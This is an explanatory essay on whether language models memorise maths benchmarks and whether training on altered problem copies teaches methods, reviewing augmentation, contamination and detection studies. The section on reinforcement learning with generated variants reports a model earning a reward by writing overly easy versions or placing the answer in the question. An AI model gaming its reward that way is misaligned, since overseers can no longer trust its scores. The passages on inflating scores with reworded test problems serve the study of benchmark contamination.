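A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of them, while working with Anthropic's internal Claude models.

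A model cannot recall the solution to an unsolved problem unless someone had already published it and specialists had missed it. That could happen with an obscure question, but is very unlikely with the Riemann hypothesis. No variant test gives as much certainty, because every variant has an original with a known solution.

The training data may still contain much of what goes into a new proof of a conjecture, including earlier partial results, statements of what would be enough to prove it, the opinion of most experts on whether it is true, and methods that worked on other problems.

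The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own methods in proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026. The method replaces a manifold, a type of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer writes that this trick and two papers that use it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He still calls the solutions "deeply creative", and remarks that mathematicians too are said to have only a few tricks that they reuse.

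Applying a known method to an unexpected problem is very different from filling new numbers into a solution template, because the model has to see that the method applies, adapt it and connect it to the rest of the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also sees more than reuse in OpenAI's release. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers and expects mathematicians to find further uses for these ideas once they understand them.

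People helped with some of these solutions, so not all of them show what a model can do alone. A model that can prove new theorems may still have memorised MATH-500. Only a test such as asking it to complete the problems from their first words could reveal this.

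## Does training on variants teach the method?

Developers can add altered copies of problems to the training set, making the same kinds of changes that testers use to detect memorisation. Researchers call this data augmentation. If the copies share only the method of solution, only the method predicts all their answers, so the model should learn it. In practice, models do become less sensitive to the details that vary between copies. But copies usually share more than the method, and models learn those other regularities too.

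### What each copy should teach

In the apple problem, Nora picked 12 apples, Sam picked 5 fewer than Nora, and Lena picked twice as many as Sam, which is 14. Each kind of copy makes a different detail useless for predicting the answer:

| What changes | Example | Answer | What the model should learn to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Lena picked double what Sam did" | 14 | The exact phrasing |
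| Names | Ravi, Chloe and Omar | 14 | Who the people are |
| Numbers | Nora picked 9 apples | 8 | The old values and the old answer |
| Order | The sentence about Lena comes first | 14 | Where each fact stands |
| Irrelevant fact | Nora also picked 3 pears | 14 | Numbers that play no part |
| Question | How many apples did Sam pick? | 7 | The habit of working out Lena's total |

If the training copies of a problem all have the same answer, a model can recognise the problem and keep answering 14 without learning the method. Changing the numbers prevents this because 14 is then wrong.

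Training on a copy with the comparison reversed, so that Nora picked 5 fewer apples than Sam, can also teach a model which details matter. Subtracting whenever the word "fewer" appears won't solve both versions.

If a program makes 10,000 copies by putting new names and numbers into the original sentences, the rule "subtract the second number from the first, then double the result" gives the right answer every time. The model learns this one template in place of many remembered answers, and training doesn't push it to learn anything else. The rule fails when the sentence about Sam comes first, where it gives 2 × (5 − 12) = −14, and when the comparison is reversed, where it gives 14 instead of 34.

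### Pears, bananas and reversed questions

Researchers were adding altered copies of word problems to training data before the current models existed. *Semantic-based Data Augmentation for Math Word Problems* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) did this for small neural networks that turned a problem into an equation, using Math23k, a set of about 23,000 Chinese problems. In one problem, a store has 390 kg of pears, 40% less than its weight of apples, and the solver must find the weight of apples, which is 650 kg. One kind of copy replaced the fruits with bananas and watermelons and kept the equation. In another, the 650 kg was given and the percentage was the unknown, so nearly the same text needed a different equation.

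Training on both kinds of copy raised the simplest of three networks from 66.1% to 71.2% on the usual test set, while the strongest slipped from 77.4% to 77.0%. The team also wrote 380 new test problems, many of them nearly identical to another that needs a different equation. On these, the three networks' scores rose from 30–33% to 52–53%. The new set was a favourable test, because the copies had given the networks practice at exactly this kind of distinction. The practice could also mislead them. In one new mistake on the usual test set, a network used an equation that fitted a reversed copy of a similar training problem.

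MetaMath, a 2023 dataset, brought augmentation to language models by rewriting problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. Training on the rewritten problems didn't prevent memorisation. MetaMath-13B, a model trained on the dataset, lost almost all of its advantage on MATH's training problems after the simple changes in MATH-Perturb.

### Shuffled facts

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, tested augmentation under tighter control. A program generated arithmetic problems that give the values of some quantities and rules for calculating others. Their method, MEND, makes copies of each training problem with the facts in random order and irrelevant facts mixed in. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on problems at the second and third of four difficulty levels and tested it on all four. For comparison, they also trained it on the unaltered questions alone,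 and on the same questions with extra solutions that had the steps in a different order.

| Order of facts in the test | Unaltered questions | Extra solutions | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the solution | 77.6% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| Random | 43.8% | 44.1% | 80.0% |
| Reversed | 37.8% | 32.9% | 80.8% |

MEND almost removed the dependence on order, but the extra solutions did not. The model trained with MEND also did better than the alternatives when the test had up to 40 irrelevant facts, even though the training copies had at most four.

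Yao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict whether a fact was needed from the model's attention (the weights that determine how much it draws on each part of the text). The classifier did much better when the model had been trained with MEND than with the other kinds of training. This suggests that MEND improved how the model selects information.

MEND helped less on problems that needed more steps than those in training. At the hardest level, with the facts in their natural order, accuracy was 37.5% with MEND, compared with 32.0% after training on unaltered questions. The test problems also came from the same sentence templates as the training problems, and MEND doesn't paraphrase anything. The model may therefore have learned to find facts in any order only when they are worded in the familiar way.

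### Exact copies and equivalent problems

If variants teach a method, they should help with new problems more than exact copies do. Spiesberger and colleagues, who trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, the benchmark of reasoning stories, also trained it on half of MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. Their MBPP results give some support to this prediction. Exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the half used for training but only 2.4 points on the other half. Equivalent tasks in different words raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points respectively. They also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, while exact copies lowered it. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

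More variation isn't always better. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on paraphrased copies hardly helped. Training on copies that combined paraphrasing with a new order and new categories, such as shapes instead of colours, lowered accuracy from 36.9% to about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the combined changes made the training problems and their solutions too different from the test. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the ZebraLogic test set, which makes these results harder to interpret.

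### How a model can be consistently wrong

A more direct way to teach a method is to train on solutions written as short programs. The computer does the arithmetic, so one correct program solves the same problem with any numbers. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on such solutions to GSM8K problems in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (2026). In one version of the training data, they replaced names and numbers with labelled variables, such as "alice_books". They then tested the models on 1,121 GSM8K problems and 6,701 variants with new numbers.

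A program can also be wrong whatever the numbers are. For the apple problem, a model might calculate 2 × Nora − 5 instead of 2 × (Nora − 5), which always gives an answer 5 too high. When Nora has 12 apples, for example, it gives 19 instead of 14. Before training on variants, a model might write the wrong program for some numbers and the right one for others. Training can make it use the same program every time, and that program may be the wrong one.

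After training, Llama's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 88.2% on the originals and from 69.2% to 74.6% on the variants. The gap between them hardly changed, going from 14.4 to 13.7 points, while Mistral's went from 8.5 to 7.2. Solutions with variables in place of names and numbers gave almost the same results as ordinary program solutions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models "learn to fail the same way", becoming more consistent without becoming more correct.

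Their own error counts, which come from scoring with automatic rounding, are more favourable. The table uses these counts to sort Llama's 1,121 problems. "After" means after training with labelled variables.

| Result across the original and its variants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 506 | 777 |
| Some correct | 598 | 299 |
| All wrong | 17 | 45 |

Consistent failures more than doubled, but the increase in consistent successes was almost ten times as large. Mistral shows the same pattern. With training, the number of problems it got right in every version rose from 236 to 411, while the number it got wrong in every version rose from 162 to 206.

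The gap between originals and variants also has causes that training couldn't remove. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the GSM8K variants have wrong answers in the answer key. These errors alone could lower the score of a model with 88% accuracy by about 7 points, although they report that removing these variants changed the gaps only modestly. Models also lost points on questions that need a whole number, such as the minimum number of books to buy, because they often failed to round, even after training on programs that did. When the scoring rounded answers automatically, Llama's gap was 7.6 points before training and 5.2 after.

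Llama's gains did not carry over to other settings. On MATH, its accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points and its answers became no more consistent. Even on GSM8K, the improvement mostly disappeared when Llama explained its solutions in words. The number of problems where it solved the original but failed at least one variant fell only from 611 to 584. A model that had learned the methods should have been able to use them in sentences as well as in programs. Llama seems to have learned something closer to a broad set of templates for writing programs that solve grade-school problems.

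The layout of training solutions can also affect how a model reasons. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve equations, using solutions that restated the current equation at different intervals. Frequent restatement improved the model's accuracy and made its steps more often correct. It also made the model more likely to go wrong when the researchers inserted a random but valid step, such as adding 5 to both sides, because the model tended to carry forward any error in the restated equation.

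### Consistency without training on variants

A model can also become more consistent simply by getting better at mathematics. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, compared models before and after ordinary further training. They took 100 competition problems, 60 of them from the 2025 and 2026 AIME exams, and made three paraphrases, three versions with new numbers and five translations of each. They gave a model 16 attempts at each variant and counted the variant as solved if any attempt was right. These are the shares of problems that models solved under all three paraphrases:

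| Model | Base model | After the team's fine-tuning | Developer's released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26% | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 65% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 5% | 21% | 20% |

For the middle column, the team trained the base models on worked solutions. The solutions for Qwen came from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Qwen's developers had also trained their smaller released models to match larger models on text that the smaller models wrote. The released DeepSeek model had been trained with reinforcement learning.

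Greater accuracy could produce most of Qwen's rise from 26% to 84%. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 56% chance of solving a paraphrase at least once in 16 attempts, and an 18% chance of solving all three paraphrases. If its chance on each attempt rises to 20%, it has a 92% chance of solving all three, even if wording affects it as much as before. The team also divided 48 attempts at the unaltered problem into three batches of 16, and the share solved in all three batches rose in the same way. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the training taught Qwen to ignore wording.

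The DeepSeek result doesn't show that reinforcement learning fails to improve consistency. The difference between 21% and 20% amounts to a single problem. DeepSeek also built the released model on its own fine-tuned version, using different data from the team's. Only the base models are shared, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, the teacher models or the amount of training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are not fully causal.

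The translated problems give clearer evidence that skills carry over. Fine-tuning on the team's mostly English data improved results in every other language tested. In Icelandic, the share of problems that Qwen3-8B solved within 16 attempts rose from 23% to 72%. Swahili results stayed far behind English, with the released Qwen3-4B solving 53% of the problems in Swahili and 88% in English.

### Reinforcement learning on generated variants

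The small models in VAR-MATH had trained by reinforcement learning and still solved many problems for only some of the numbers. One possible cause is that a model can keep earning rewards by repeating solutions to a fixed set of problems. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@1*, tried to prevent this by having the model write new variants throughout training:

1. The model attempts a training problem several times.
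2. If it succeeds only occasionally, it uses one of its correct solutions to write new versions of the problem with the same answer.
3. It attempts the new versions and earns a reward when it gets the original answer.
4. It also earns a reward for writing a version that it solves some of the time.

At first, the model could earn the fourth reward by making its versions too easy, with heavy hints or even the answer in the question. The team therefore stopped rewarding versions that the model solved too often. But a version that accidentally changes the correct answer can still pass the check if the model sometimes gives the original answer, and training would then reward a wrong answer.

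Qwen2.5-32B averaged 28.8% on AIME 2024 after standard reinforcement learning and 39.3% after training with variants. On AIME 2025, its average rose from 30.0% to 40.5%. The 2025 gain is better evidence, because smaller Qwen2.5 models could complete some AIME 2024 problems from memory but none from 2025. Extra training explains part of the improvement. Across six sets of hard problems, average accuracy was 22.5% after standard training, 24.6% after standard training extended to as many problem–solution pairs as the variant method used, and 27.9% with variants.

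The training also taught the model a new pattern, that answers are integers. All of the roughly 17,000 training problems had integer answers, and the variants changed the wording but kept the same answers. On MATH-500, where many answers take other forms, the model scored 82.6% before training, 87.0% after standard reinforcement learning and 75.6% after training on variants. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the integer format. When they added 8,000 problems with other kinds of answer, the score rose to 88.6%.

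The method improved results in mathematics but brought almost no gain on unrelated tasks. The average over nine benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense and programming was 73.4% before reinforcement learning, 73.0% after standard reinforcement learning and 73.8% after reinforcement learning with variants. The variants may have prevented a small loss.

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) uses variants to control difficulty. It turns problems that are too hard for a model into simpler versions, so that the model sometimes earns a reward, and then gradually raises the difficulty. This helps the model start learning, but what it learns may not extend beyond the training problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) had models find several inputs that a text-processing function turns into a given output. Models could use the right strategy on problems like those in training and still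 have trouble with harder ones, such as those with longer outputs or more solutions. MEND similarly helped little when a problem needed an extra step.

### Why variant tests wear out

Training on variants of test problems can raise a score as effectively as leaking the answers. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 13B on reworded GSM8K test problems. The model's accuracy on the original problems rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. In one rewording, Janet's ducks "produce" 16 eggs a day instead of laying them, and she eats three for her "morning meal" instead of breakfast. A filter that looks for ten consecutive words shared with a test problem did not detect these reworded problems.

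Models can be trained on variants of test problems by accident. Yang and colleagues used a language model to compare training data with test problems, and found rewordings of 769 of the 5,000 MATH test problems in MathInstruct, a public training set, and of 79 in MATH's own training set. They also found a GSM8K training problem about the ages of Diane, Alex and Allison that differs from a test problem about Emil's family only in its names, numbers and phrasing. They left open whether that should count as contamination.

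Spiesberger and colleagues later showed that a realistic amount of such material is enough to raise test scores. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are equivalent to any given MBPP problem. To reproduce this rate with MuSR, they wrote four equivalents of each of 125 problems and mixed them into 10,000 training examples. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy on MuSR problems with no equivalents in the data was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. Filters remain a weak defence, since all the standard ones together removed at most 11% of the equivalents that the team found for either of two programming benchmarks.

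Like the benchmark it came from, a public set of variants can end up in training data. Once a model is trained on problems from the same templates, it can learn those templates, and its accuracy will drop less on the variants whether or not it has learned a more general method. A small drop on GSM-Symbolic is therefore weaker evidence of a general method for a model trained in 2026 than for one trained before the set came out. Putting new numbers into an old template doesn't fix the problem, because the model has already learned to handle new numbers in that template. The tester needs either a kind of change that the training problems didn't include, such as a reversed comparison, or entirely new problems.

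It is also hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it has had this practice. In *Beyond Compression*, Li and colleagues trained models on 200 problems, 10 or 20 times each, then tested standard detection methods, which look for unusually high probabilities on the correct answers. Given a problem the model had trained on and one it hadn't, the methods picked out the one it had trained on 54% to 65% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. One of the methods had already scored 65% on DeepSeek-Math before the extra training.
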